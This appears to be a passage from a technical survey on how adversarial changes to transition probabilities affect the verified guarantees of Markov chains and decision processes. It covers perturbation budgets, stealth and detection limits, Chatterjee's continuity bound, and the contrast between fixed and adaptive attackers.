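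The margin needed for estimation error roughly halves when the number of observations quadruples, but more data does not reduce an attacker's power. A designer who has to allow for both can add the two margins if they are measured in max, L1 or Euclidean distance. For example, if the true system is within 0.02 of the estimate and an attacker shifts it by 0.05, the result is within 0.07 of the estimate. Margins measured in KL divergence cannot be added like this.

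### Staying unnoticed

Oakley and colleagues also let ε represent how large a change an attacker can make without being detected. Whether max distance suits this purpose depends on how quickly a defender could recognise different changes of the same size.

Take a defender of the message protocol who knows that the channel loses a message with probability 0.1 normally and 0.2 under attack, and who starts with even odds between the two. A lost message is twice as likely under attack, so each loss doubles the odds of an attack. Each delivery multiplies them by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. During an attack, a fifth of attempts fail, so the logarithm of the odds grows on average by

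0.2 · ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.044 per attempt.

This is the KL divergence defined above. Odds of 1,000 to 1 have a natural logarithm of 6.9, which the average log odds reach after about 156 attempts. The table shows the same calculation for a channel that is already poor and for the attack that creates a transition to *broken*.

| Change | Max distance | Nats per attempt | Attempts before detection |
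|---|---|---|---|
| loss rate from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.044 | about 156 |
| loss rate from 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.020 | about 340 |
| *try* → *broken* from 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 | infinite | 10 on average |

The nominal model gives the transition to *broken* probability zero, so a defender who trusts the model needs to see that transition only once to know that something is wrong. On average, it first occurs on the tenth attempt. The three changes have the same max distance, but one takes more than thirty times as long to detect as another.

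An attack with a smaller max distance can be easier to detect. To lower the probability of delivery from 0.99 to 0.95, a structure-preserving attacker needs a change of 0.124, while one who can use *broken* needs only 0.036. Detecting the larger change at odds of 1,000 to 1 takes about 106 attempts, but the first transition to *broken*, which reveals the smaller change, comes after about 28 attempts on average.

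How long 156 attempts take depends on the traffic. A busy sender makes that many within minutes, but a warehouse robot that passes a certain corner once a day needs five months, and an attacker there could cause a lot of trouble in that time.

### Budgets based on detectability

Russo and Proutiere call an attack ε-stealthy if its information rate I is at most ε. The information rate is the KL divergence of the attacked row from the nominal row, averaged over the states and actions that occur under attack. They object to limiting attacks by a norm, a practice that comes from research on images, where small changes to pixels are hard to see. In their view, a small norm does not make an attack stealthy, because stealth depends on the defender's detection method and on how the system moves between states.

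Averaging over steps gives little weight to changes in rarely visited rows. In the message protocol with a loss rate of 0.2, the system spends about 36% of its steps in *try*, so the 0.044 nats per attempt become an information rate of about 0.016 nats per step.

The information rate I limits how quickly any detector can detect an attack. Russo and Proutiere note that if a defender accepts one false alarm every T steps on average, the worst-case average delay before detection is at least about ln(T)/I steps for large T. With one false alarm every million steps, the attack on the message protocol would run for about 870 steps before detection, during which the sender handles some 250 messages. CUSUM, a standard detector that adds up the evidence as it arrives, achieves this minimum delay as T grows.

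Russo and Proutiere keep the rate finite by forbidding the attacker to cause transitions that are impossible in the nominal system. Their attackers are therefore structure-preserving, as are those of Oakley and colleagues, but for a different reason. In a simulation of a manager who orders stock under uncertain demand, they compared an attack that could shift each order by at most three units with one limited to an information rate of 0.21. Both reduced the manager's reward by a similar amount, but the second took roughly three times as long to detect.

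These calculations assume that the defender knows what the attack looks like. *Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs* (Santi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also analyses a defender who knows only the nominal system. This defender counts the observed transitions, computes the KL divergence of the observed rows from the nominal ones, weighted by how often each state occurred, and raises the alarm if the result exceeds a threshold η. For a fixed attack, the observed frequencies converge to those of the attacked chain, so the attacks that the test misses in the long run are those whose information rate is below η. A designer who uses such a test can set the budget ε to η, the information rate above which the test eventually detects an attack.

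A lower threshold catches more attacks but needs more observations to keep false alarms rare. Santi and colleagues prove that a defender who sees the states will eventually detect any fixed attack that alters the transition matrix, provided that the system keeps returning to all its states. Since the satisfaction probability depends only on that matrix, a fixed attack cannot lower it in such a system without eventually being detected, though it may do damage before then.

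Attackers who falsify what the victim sees can escape this limit. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) give an example with two initial states of probability 1/3 and 2/3. The attacker always reports the first state as the second, and reports the second as the first half the time. The victim still sees the two states with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, but its expected reward falls from 1 to 1/6. They call this a perfect illusory attack, because the KL divergence between the distributions of what the victim sees with and without the attack is zero.

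For imperfect attacks, they limit the divergence over the whole run instead of the average per step. An ε-illusory attack keeps the KL divergence between the normal and the attacked distribution of observed runs at or below ε. This restricts every possible test. If α is the probability of a false alarm and β the probability of missing an attack, then

α · ln(α/(1 − β)) + (1 − α) · ln((1 − α)/β) ≤ ε.

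With ε = 0.1 and a false alarm rate of 5%, no test detects the attack with a probability above about 0.21. This budget is strict for long runs. For example, raising the loss rate in the message protocol from 0.1 to 0.2 would use it up in fewer than three attempts.

Franzmeyer and colleagues put the nominal distribution first in the divergence, whereas Russo and Proutiere put the attacked one first. The order matters when an attack adds transitions. Moving a probability of 0.1 from *delivered* to *broken* gives an infinite divergence per attempt with the attacked row first, but only 0.106 nats with the nominal row first. The first transition to *broken* reveals the attack, but a short run may end before it happens.

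When the nominal distribution is its first argument, KL divergence also gives the rate at which the probability of missing an attack falls as observations accumulate, for a fixed limit on false alarms. This is the Chernoff-Stein lemma, which Santi and colleagues adapt to Markov chains. *Decentralized Stealth Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses the lemma to justify measuring how detectable falsified sensor readings are by their KL divergence. But the lemma describes what happens as the number of observations goes to infinity, and *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) cautions that KL divergence may be a poor measure of stealth over a finite period.

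All of these defenders know the nominal probabilities. An agent trained by reinforcement learning may know only its learned values, which estimate the future reward from each state and action. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who feeds such an agent false states, drawn from the attacker's own estimate of the transition probabilities. The agent checks whether rewards and next states agree on average with its learned values. For each state and action, the error in the attacker's estimate shifts the expected value. Detection without false alarms is guaranteed only if the smallest of these shifts exceeds 2(1 + γ) times a bound on the error in the agent's learned values. With γ = 0.9 and values accurate to within 0.1, the shift must exceed 0.38. An attacker whose errors only move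 probability between next states of equal reward and value produces no shift, however large the errors are in L1 distance.

A designer can also set a level of damage and ask how well an attacker could hide an attack that causes it. For a given drop in long-run average reward, Russo and Proutiere use linear programming to efficiently minimise an upper bound on the information rate. A designer can then compare policies by how detectable a harmful attack would be. Dong and Teixeira (2026), in *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, apply the same idea to linear control systems with random noise, where an attacker adds a bias to some of the sensors. They tune the system's state estimator to maximise the KL divergence of the least detectable attack with a given impact.

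## Attacks that add or remove transitions

When a requirement has no deadline, which transitions an attacker can add or remove may matter more than the size of the budget ε. Suppose a safe state returns to itself with probability 1, and an attacker adds a transition from it to a hazard with probability 0.01. The system then enters the hazard within k steps with probability 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is 0.096 for ten steps and 0.634 for a hundred. Over an unlimited number of steps, the probability rises from 0 before the attack to 1 after it.

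| Leak ε | within 10 steps | within 100 steps | within 10,000 steps | eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.634 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.632 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reducing the leak probability ε only delays the system's entry into the hazard, which takes 1/ε steps on average. As ε shrinks, the probability of entering the hazard by any fixed deadline falls smoothly to 0, but the probability of ever entering it stays at 1 for every positive ε and drops to 0 only at ε = 0.

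### Which requirements are at risk

Jumps of this kind can only raise the probability of eventually reaching a state. That probability is the limit of the probabilities of reaching the state within k steps, which never decrease as k grows. For a large enough k, the k-step probability is close to the eventual one. A tiny attack hardly changes the k-step probability, and the eventual probability after the attack is at least as large. A small enough attack therefore cannot abruptly lower the probability of reaching a goal, even if it adds transitions, but it can abruptly raise the probability of reaching a hazard. This makes tiny added transitions most dangerous to requirements that must always hold.

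In the message protocol, a structure-preserving attack on *try* with a budget below 0.9 leaves every attempt some chance of success, so the message still arrives eventually with probability 1. If the attacker can use the dead end *broken* with ε = 0.1, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 and ends in *broken* with probability 0.1. A loss only leads to another attempt, so the message eventually arrives with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1) = 8/9, or about 0.889. The probability of delivery within four steps is already 0.88, so allowing more time undoes almost none of the harm, whereas it undoes all the harm of the structure-preserving attack.

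For a general budget ε, the probability of eventual delivery under this attack is 1 − ε/0.9, which falls smoothly from 1 as ε increases. But the probability of delivering infinitely many messages drops from 1 in the nominal chain to 0 at both ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.001. At ε = 0.1, the protocol breaks down on each message with probability 1/9, so it delivers eight messages on average before stopping permanently. At ε = 0.001, it delivers 899 on average.

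### Chatterjee's bound

Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, proved that such jumps cannot happen under certain conditions. The theorem covers games in which two players choose actions and chance then determines the next state, including the special cases of Markov decision processes (one player) and Markov chains (no players). It applies to parity objectives, which assign each state a number and require the smallest number that a run visits infinitely often to be even. Eventually reaching a goal, always avoiding a hazard and delivering infinitely many messages can all be expressed this way.

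Chatterjee calls two systems structurally equivalent if they have the same states and actions and allow exactly the same transitions. The theorem measures the difference between them by a ratio distance d. To compute d, one divides the larger of each transition's two probabilities by the smaller, takes the largest quotient and subtracts 1. If one probability in a chain rises from 0.10 to 0.11, another falls from 0.80 to 0.79 and the rest stay the same, d is 0.1.

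For structurally equivalent systems with n states, the satisfaction probabilities from any state, under the players' best choices, differ by at most

(1 + d)²ⁿ − 1.

This goes to 0 as d does, so the probabilities change continuously. Without structural equivalence, some transition has probability 0 in only one of the two systems, so d is infinite. Chatterjee uses a two-state example much like the leak above to show that structural equivalence is necessary even for Markov chains. In that example, the probability of visiting the second state infinitely often jumps from 0 to 1.

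The proof uses a formula by Freidlin and Wentzell that gives the probability of reaching the goal as a fraction. Each way of choosing one outgoing transition from every state in which the run has not yet ended, without creating a cycle, contributes the product of the chosen probabilities. The denominator is the sum of all these products, and the numerator is the sum of those whose chosen transitions lead from the initial state to the goal. For example, suppose the nominal chain of the message protocol already includes the transition to *broken*, with the probabilities just given. The states *start* and *lost* have one transition each, and choosing *try* → *lost* would create a cycle. This leaves two products, 0.8 and 0.1, so the result is again 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1).

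Every product has at most n factors, and an attack multiplies or divides each factor by at most 1 + d. The numerator and the denominator therefore each change by a factor of at most (1 + d)ⁿ, and the fraction by at most (1 + d)²ⁿ. Since a probability never exceeds 1, the bound follows. For other parity objectives, Chatterjee writes the satisfaction probability as a limit of discounted rewards. This argument gives the same bound for every set of discount factors, so the bound also holds in the limit. To extend the bound to decision processes, Chatterjee takes the best policy for one system and applies it in the other.

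### What the bound is worth in practice

The protocol with *broken* has five states. If an attacker moves 0.001 from *delivered* to *broken*, d is 0.01 and the bound is 1.01¹⁰ − 1 = 0.105, while the true loss is 0.0011. If the attacker moves 0.01, the true loss is 0.011, but the bound is 1.59, which is uninformative because a probability cannot change by more than 1. The proof allows a tighter bound, because rows that the attacker cannot change contribute the same factors in both systems. If only *try* is vulnerable, n can be replaced by 1, which gives bounds of 0.020 and 0.21 for these two attacks.

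Chatterjee also states the bound in terms of max distance, replacing d with ε/η, where η is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal system. This replacement is slightly too small. For example, if η is 0.1 and an attack halves a probability of 0.1, the change is 0.05, so ε/η is 0.5, but d is 1. For a budget below η, the safe replacement is ε/(η − ε), which the paper's appendix uses in one place.

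Rare transitions make a system sensitive to small changes in their probabilities. For example, if a system in some state moves to the goal with probability 0.01 at each step, moves to a hazard with probability 0.01, and otherwise stays where it is, it eventually reaches the goal with probability 0.5. Moving 0.001 of probability from the goal to the hazard lowers this to 0.45, a loss fifty times as large as the change.

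For small ε the bound is about 2nε/η, and Chatterjee uses a walk along a line of n states to show that this growth with n is unavoidable. At each inner state the walker goes left or right with probability ½, and the walk stops on reaching either end. A walk that starts in the middle stops at the left end with probability ½. If an attacker raises the probability of going left by ε at every inner state, this becomes about ½ + nε/2. The bound allows a change of 4nε, eight times as much, but no general bound could grow more slowly with the number of states, which is why Chatterjee calls it asymptotically optimal. In a chain with a million states and a smallest probability of 0.01, the bound drops below 1 only when ε is under about 3.5 billionths. For a model of that size, the theorem guarantees continuity but gives no useful number, so a designer has to compute the worst attack.

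A memoryless deterministic policy that is optimal for a nominal Markov decision process stays within τ of the best possible value in every structurally equivalent process whose max distance from it is at most (η/2) · ((1 + τ/2)^(1/(2n)) − 1). With five states, η = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, this permits changes of up to 0.00024. For two-player zero-sum stochastic games in general, *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) lists as open the question of whether one near-optimal strategy works in all nearby games. Solan proved in 2003 that the values of nearby games converge, under conditions that include adding no transitions.

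Continuity also fails for formulas that contain a probability threshold, which the framework of Oakley and colleagues permits. In the earlier example ◇ P≥0.9(○ delivered), the inner statement holds only in *try*, where the next step delivers the message with probability exactly 0.9. A structure-preserving attack that lowers this probability even slightly reduces the satisfaction probability of the whole formula from 1 to 0.

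### Removing transitions

The structure-preserving attackers of Oakley and colleagues may delete transitions but not add them, whereas structural equivalence forbids both.

Removal can be just as abrupt. Suppose a system stays in a waiting state with probability 0.99 and moves to the goal with probability 0.01, its only exit. It reaches the goal eventually with probability 1. A structure-preserving attacker with ε = 0.01 can delete the exit, and the probability falls to 0. With a slightly smaller budget of 0.0099, the exit keeps a probability of 0.0001. The system then needs 10,000 steps on average instead of 100, but it still reaches the goal with certainty. With a deadline of 100 steps, there is no jump:

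| Budget ε | goal within 100 steps | goal eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.634 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 0.394 | 1 |
| 0.009 | 0.095 | 1 |
| 0.0099 | 0.010 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

An added leak can cause a jump at any positive budget, but removing a transition requires a budget at least as large as its probability. If ε is smaller than every positive probability in the vulnerable rows, the attacker cannot remove any transitions, and every structure-preserving attack produces a structurally equivalent chain. A designer can easily check this condition. Once ε reaches the smallest of these probabilities, Chatterjee's bound no longer covers all structure-preserving attacks. In the message protocol, for example, the attacker can delete *try* → *delivered* at ε = 0.9, and the probability of eventual delivery falls from 1 to 0.

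The abrupt losses occur when a deletion cuts off the last route to the goal from some group of states. Some removals are harmless. In the small chain with a hazard from the section on threat models, one structure-preserving attack deletes the transition from state 1 to itself, which creates no trap because the system can still leave that state.

Whether the attacker can set a probability to 0 or only approach 0 therefore matters. *Qualitative Reachability for Open Interval Markov Chains* (Sproston, 2018) studies chains in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities. If the range for the only exit is all numbers strictly between 0 and 1, every chain with fixed probabilities reaches the exit with certainty. If the range includes 0, the minimum probability of reaching the exit is 0. Sproston gives efficient algorithms for finding the states from which the probability of reaching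 a target is exactly 0 or 1, in some or in all of the possible chains.

Sproston also states that, when the ranges include their endpoints, an attacker can delete a set of transitions from a row exactly when each of them may have probability 0 and the upper limits of the remaining transitions sum to at least 1. In a row with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 and a maximum distance of 0.1, the attacker can delete either of the small entries but not both, because the third can rise only to 0.9.

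### Merging states before the analysis

Analysts often shrink a large model by merging states that behave alike, but an attack can make such a merger unsafe. In *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains*, Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026) ask which mergers survive changes that may remove transitions but not add them, the same changes that a structure-preserving attacker can make. They prove that if two states behave identically under all arbitrarily small changes of this kind, they also do so under larger ones. The safety of the merger therefore depends only on which transitions the chain allows, not on ε. If an attacker could also add transitions, hardly any merger would be safe, because the attacker could give one of the two states a transition to a differently labelled state and leave the other unchanged.

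An arbitrarily small perturbation can also make the distance between two states jump. A standard measure of this distance is the smallest probability, over all ways of running the chain from both states in parallel, that the two runs ever show different labels. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) gives a pair of states whose distance is 0.05 but jumps to 1 after such a perturbation. An analyst who accepted errors of 0.1 and calculated the result for only one of these states could be badly wrong about the other. The paper also gives an efficient test for whether the distance between two states can jump.

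### Unknown states

Oakley and colleagues leave the analysis of spare states, which represent conditions the designer did not anticipate, to later work. Part of that analysis is simple when the requirement is to reach a goal, because no unknown state can be worse than a dead end, from which the probability of success is 0. The designer can therefore model all unknown conditions as one dead end without knowing how many there are or what happens in them.

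This works only if the budget limits the total probability the attacker can move. Under a max-distance budget, each spare state gives the attacker another entry to raise. If the message protocol has two dead ends and ε is 0.1, the attacker can take 0.1 from *delivered* and 0.1 from *lost* and give 0.1 to each dead end. The probability of eventual delivery falls to 0.8, compared with 8/9 for a single dead end. If the total probability moved is limited to 0.1, the probability of delivery is 8/9 however many dead ends the model contains.

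A model may include dangerous states that are unreachable until an attacker adds transitions. Oakley and colleagues model a robot on a 3 by 3 grid with two hazards, one of which the robot can never enter in the nominal chain. When they let an attacker control three cells and add transitions, the worst attack made that hazard reachable. An analyst who had deleted unreachable states from the model would have missed this attack.

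### Transitions that nobody has observed

A modeller who builds a chain from records usually gives probability 0 to any transition that never occurred. *Verifying the Long-Run Behavior of Probabilistic System Models* (Serrano Llerena, Böhme and colleagues, 2018) describes a company that models the life of its mobile apps this way. In the model, the company abandons two thirds of its apps early, and these stay abandoned forever. The long-run probability that an app is in the app store and free of reported bugs is 0.033. If the estimated probabilities are off by a total of 0.001, it stays between 0.0329 and 0.0331.

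These limits assume that the errors affect only transitions already in the model. Suppose the company occasionally revives an abandoned app and returns it to early development. However rarely this happens, no app stays abandoned for ever, and the long-run probability rises from 0.033 to 0.1. An error of 0.0005 in a row that the modeller took to be certain has a far larger effect than the same error elsewhere.

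Data alone cannot rule out such transitions. If a transition has not occurred in N visits to a state, one can say with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 3/N. After 1,000 visits without the transition, its probability could still be 0.003, in which case it would occur at least once in the next 100 visits with probability 0.26 and in the next 1,000 with probability 0.95. The records therefore give little reassurance about a period as long as the one they cover, and none about eventual behaviour.

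Chatterjee argues that structural equivalence is still often realistic, because designers usually know which variables a system can update in each state and have to estimate only the probabilities. This is a good argument about measurement error in a system that works as designed, but it is much weaker against an attacker who has taken over a component, because the attacker may change what the component can do. Oakley and colleagues point out that a model built from observations misses malicious transitions that nobody has yet explored. Observing a state many times before an attack does not solve this problem, because the attack may add transitions that were not possible before.

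The designer can instead use knowledge of the mechanism to decide which transitions are vulnerable. The list can leave out a robot's jump across the warehouse, for example, but should include the effects of a hijacked receiver's false acknowledgements. If the designer can neither rule out nor measure some transitions, the analysis can still be informative when the system only has to stay safe for a limited time. Over 100 steps, a leak of 0.0001 per step lowers the probability of staying safe by at most 0.01. Without a time limit, even a leak a thousand times smaller can reduce that probability to zero.

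## When the attacker chooses: once or at every step

Every attack so far has come from a fixed attacker, who changes the transition matrix once, before the run starts. Someone who replaces a relay's firmware or moves a shelf is a fixed attacker. An adaptive attacker picks a new perturbed row at every step and can take into account everything that has happened so far. For example, a person with a radio transmitter near the receiver can watch the traffic and adjust the noise between attempts.

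An adaptive attacker can copy a fixed one by picking the same row at every visit to a state, so it can do at least as much harm. A proof of robustness against adaptive attackers therefore also covers fixed ones. Whether an adaptive attacker can do more harm depends on the requirement and on whether the attacker can change each row independently of the others.

### Interval Markov chains

An interval Markov chain gives each transition probability a lower and an upper limit instead of a single value. Jonsson and Larsen introduced the model, as did Kozine and Utkin independently, but the two pairs interpreted it differently. Sen, Viswanathan and Agha (2006), in *Model-Checking Markov Chains in the Presence of Uncertainties*, compared the two interpretations and named them. In an "uncertain Markov chain", the environment picks one chain within the limits at the start, and every transition follows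 it. In an "interval Markov decision process", the environment picks a row of probabilities within the limits before every transition, and its choice may depend on the whole path so far.

Their motivating example is a channel that loses messages. The loss rate may depend on the medium that carries the messages, which fits a single choice at the start. It may instead depend on events that change over time and that the modeller does not fully understand, which fits a choice at every step. Researchers who study robust decision processes call these two readings static and dynamic uncertainty.

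Oakley and colleagues show that their max-distance perturbation sets are interval chains. Each vulnerable transition gets the limits

lower: P(s, s′) − min(ε, P(s, s′))

upper: P(s, s′) + min(ε, 1 − P(s, s′))

and for every other transition both limits equal P(s, s′). For a structure-preserving attacker, the designer leaves transitions with probability 0 off the list. In the message protocol with ε = 0.1, *try* → *lost* gets the interval from 0 to 0.2 and *try* → *delivered* the interval from 0.8 to 1. A chain lies within the limits exactly when it belongs to the perturbation set. Verifying robustness thus amounts to checking every chain within the limits against the designer's threshold. This is the fixed reading.

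### Why adapting gains nothing without a deadline

If the system only has to reach a goal eventually, fixed and adaptive attackers can lower the satisfaction probability of an interval chain to the same value. Chen, Han and Kwiatkowska (2013) give a short proof in *On the complexity of model checking interval-valued discrete time Markov chains*. They treat the adaptive attacker as the agent in a Markov decision process whose actions in each state are the rows that the limits allow. There are infinitely many such rows, but they form a shape with finitely many corners, and the attacker needs only the corners. Some memoryless deterministic policy minimises the probability of reaching the goal. An attacker with such a policy picks the same row at every visit to a state, so its rows make up a single chain within the limits, which a fixed attacker can pick at the start.

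Memory does not help the attacker here. Let x(s) be the lowest probability of reaching the goal from s that an adaptive attack can achieve. Without a deadline, the past does not affect what can happen after s, so x(s) is the same at every visit. The attacker does best to put as much probability as it can on the next states with the lowest x, and because their ranking never changes, it can use the same rows at every visit. With these rows, x solves the linear equations of the attacked chain. The chain's probability of reaching the goal is the least nonnegative solution of those equations, so it is at most x.

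The same argument works for until requirements, where a hazard is another dead end. Suilen and colleagues report a matching result for rewards, by Iyengar, that holds for any perturbation set whose rows are independent.

### A three-step example

With a deadline, the past matters because it determines how many steps remain. Suppose a system in state *a* moves to the goal with probability 0.5, stays in *a* with probability 0.3 and moves to *b* with probability 0.2. From *b*, it always reaches the goal in exactly two steps. The system must reach the goal within three steps, and the attacker may shift up to 0.1 of probability between staying in *a* and moving to *b*.

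| Attacker | Probability of staying, three steps left | Probability of staying, two steps left | Goal within two steps from *a* | Goal within three steps from *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.895 |
| fixed | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| adaptive | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

With three steps left, a system that moves to *b* reaches the goal just in time, so the attacker prefers to keep it in *a*. With two steps left, a move to *b* comes one step too late, while staying in *a* still leaves one attempt that succeeds with probability 0.5, so the attacker prefers *b*.

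A fixed attacker has to use the same row at both steps. If u is the probability of staying, the satisfaction probability is 1 − 0.5u + 0.5u², which falls as u rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The fixed attacker therefore chooses 0.4, even though this helps the system when two steps remain. The resulting loss is 0.015, compared with 0.055 for the adaptive attacker. A designer who tolerates a loss of 0.03 would find the system robust against the fixed attacker but not the adaptive one.

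One can also describe the difference by giving the chain a separate copy of each state for every number of remaining steps. In this larger chain, an adaptive attacker needs no memory, because it can choose different rows for "*a* with three steps left" and "*a* with two steps left". A fixed attacker must choose the same row for all copies of *a*.

Adapting can also hide an attack. The defender in Santi and colleagues' model can eventually detect a fixed attack by counting transitions, but an adaptive attacker can make its changes cancel out in the counts. Suppose the example system starts again after every run, and the attacker sets the probability of staying to 0.341 with three steps left and to 0.2 after that. Over many runs, 50% of the transitions out of *a* lead to the goal, 30% back to *a* and 20% to *b*, as in the nominal chain. Yet the satisfaction probability is 0.864, which is lower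 than a fixed attacker can achieve with the full budget. To detect this attack, the defender would have to count transitions separately for each number of remaining steps or record missed deadlines.

### Which earlier results depend on this

The experiments by Oakley and colleagues described above all have deadlines and fixed attackers. An adaptive attacker with the same budget might do more harm than was reported. It cannot if, for every row it can change, the next states rank in the same order from worst to best however many steps remain, because the same altered row is then the worst choice at every step.

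The message protocol, Zeroconf and the small chain with a hazard all meet this condition, so for each of them the worst fixed attack is also the worst adaptive one. In the message protocol, moving from *try* to *delivered* is always best for the system, and moving to *broken* is never better than moving to *lost*. In Zeroconf, a device never benefits from hearing about an address clash later. In the small chain, a run from state 0 has to pass through state 1 to reach the goal, so its chance of success is never better than that of a run already in state 1.

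In the grids, the ranking of cells can change as the deadline approaches. With plenty of time left, a robot may be better off in a cell far from both the goal and the hazards than in one next to both, but with one step left, the far cell is worse. This could make a noticeable difference in the 3 by 3 grid, where the deadline is six steps. In the 5 by 5 grid, the robot has 200 steps, so the ranking probably changes only near the end, when most successful runs are already over.

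A designer unsure which kind of attacker to expect can use the adaptive worst case as a safe estimate. When there is a deadline, it is also the easier of the two worst cases to compute. It may be too pessimistic, because an attacker can adapt only if it observes the system's state and knows the time left.

### Requirements that depend on the past

An attacker can benefit from knowing the past even without a deadline. Suppose a robot has to visit two shelves, in either order, before its battery fails. From the corridor it goes to shelf A with probability 0.4 and to shelf B with probability 0.4, and its battery fails with probability 0.2. From either shelf it returns to the corridor. Without an attack, it visits both shelves with probability 0.533. A fixed attacker who can shift 0.1 of probability from one shelf to the other makes the same shelf less likely throughout, which lowers the probability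 of visiting both to 0.514. An adaptive attacker with the same limit can wait until the robot has visited one shelf and then make the other less likely, which lowers it to 0.48.

*Satisfiability Bounds for ω-regular Properties in Interval-valued Markov Chains* (Dutreix and Coogan, 2018) handles such requirements by combining the chain with an automaton that records progress, such as which shelves the robot has already visited. In the combined chain, the system meets the requirement if it reaches one of certain groups of states and stays there. Each transition of the original chain can appear several times in the combined one, and an adaptive attacker may give each copy a different probability.

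Sen and colleagues point out another difference for formulas with at least two probability statements. Suppose a state moves to *x* with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 and otherwise to *y*. Consider the formula "the next state is *x* with probability at least 0.5, or it is *y* with probability at least 0.5". Every chain within these limits satisfies it, because the two probabilities sum to 1. Under the adaptive reading, each statement has to hold against its own worst attack, and the formula fails because the attacker can lower either probability to 0.4.

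### Rows that change together

The proof for eventual reachability relies on being able to combine the worst rows for different states into one permitted chain. This always works for rectangular perturbation sets, in which the rows are independent. Interval chains are rectangular, and so are all four threat models of Oakley and colleagues. (For decision processes, some authors require independence only between states, so that the rows for different actions in the same state may depend on each other.)

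A rectangular set can misdescribe an attacker whose single action changes many rows. For example, a jammer might be able to raise a channel's loss rate from 0.3 to at most 0.4, by the same amount in every state. Half of all runs succeed only if the system receives a genuine command, and the other half only if the channel loses a false stop order. With loss rate q, the success probability is ½(1 − q) + ½q, which is 0.5 whatever q is, so a jammer that has to fix its power in advance cannot lower it. A rectangular set would also allow a loss rate of 0.4 for genuine commands and 0.3 for false orders, which gives a success probability of 0.45.

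The link between the rows matters here because losses hurt in one state and help in another. Where every loss hurts, as in the chain of ten relays, the worst attack in the rectangular set raises all loss rates to their maximum. A single jammer can do that too, so the rectangular set gives the right answer even though it contains many attacks the jammer could not carry out. The rectangular set gives the wrong answer when an obstacle can block only one aisle of a warehouse, because it lets the attacker block every aisle at once.

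The rectangular extension of a set is the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Using the extension can overstate the harm but never understate it, so a system that is robust against the extension is also robust against the real attacker. A system that fails this test may still be safe.

Adaptive attackers can avoid such links between rows. A jammer that can tell genuine commands from false orders can switch on only for the commands, and so reach 0.45 with one transmitter. Grand-Clément (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that for discounted rewards and memoryless policies, an attacker who picks a new matrix at every step after seeing the current state does exactly as much harm as the rectangular extension allows, because only one row of each matrix has any effect. An obstacle that can follow the robot from aisle to aisle is as harmful as having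 an obstacle in every aisle.

An attacker who must choose each matrix before seeing the current state is still bound by the links between rows, but can gain by varying its choice. In an example by Grand-Clément, a system with two states starts in state 0 and earns a reward of 1 whenever it stays in the same state. Both rows are the same in every permitted matrix, so the next state is 0 with probability λ, whatever the current state. An adaptive attacker can alternate between λ = 0 and λ = 1, which makes the system move at every step and earn nothing. A fixed attacker must keep to one λ and, with a discount factor of 0.9, cannot push the total reward below about 4.99 out of a possible 10. Fixed and adaptive attackers can therefore differ greatly for sets with linked rows, even without a deadline.

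### How hard linked rows are to analyse

For a fixed attacker, links between rows make the worst case much harder to find. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that the problem is NP-hard in general, even when the agent's policy is given, as *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) recounts, so an efficient method for all uncertainty sets with such links is unlikely to exist.

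Grand-Clément shows that the problem stays this hard even if all rows have to be identical. The proof uses a network of points, some joined by lines. The attacker picks one probability distribution over the points, and the system draws its next point from it at every step. A move along a line earns nothing, and any other step, including staying put, earns 1. A theorem of Motzkin and Straus implies that the attacker does best by spreading the probability evenly over the largest group of points that are all joined to one another. If this group has ω members, the system earns a reward only when it stays put, which has probability 1/ω. An efficient method for finding the worst attack would therefore also find the size of the largest such group in any network, which is a classic hard problem.

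Links between rows are easier to handle in a factor model, where each row is a known mixture of a few distributions and the attacker can change only those distributions. Grand-Clément proves that if rewards do not depend on the next state, the worst case is the same as for the rectangular extension. A distribution that favours bad next states does harm in every row that uses it, so the attacker never has to weigh one row against another.

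*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studies budgets for the whole matrix, such as the total Euclidean budget that Oakley and colleagues suggested. An attacker can divide a total budget among the rows in infinitely many ways, and each division gives a rectangular set. Kumar and colleagues use this structure to derive policy-evaluation algorithms that clearly outperform brute-force search in their experiments.

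### Limits on effort over time

The budget ε does not limit how often an adaptive attacker acts, but a jammer with a small battery may have to choose when to act. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts disturbances. A disturbance overrides the agent's action for one step and replaces that action's row with a different one, however large the change. A policy's breaking point is the smallest number of disturbances an attacker needs to make the policy miss its required satisfaction probability.

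The worst-case breaking point is based on the largest number of disturbances the attacker uses in any run, and the expected breaking point on the average over all runs. In one example, the system has to reach the goal with a probability above 0.4. One disturbance is not enough to prevent this but two are, so the worst-case breaking point is 2. The expected breaking point is only 1.1, because the attacker always disturbs the system in the initial state, but only half the runs reach the next state, where the attacker disturbs it with a probability of 0.2.

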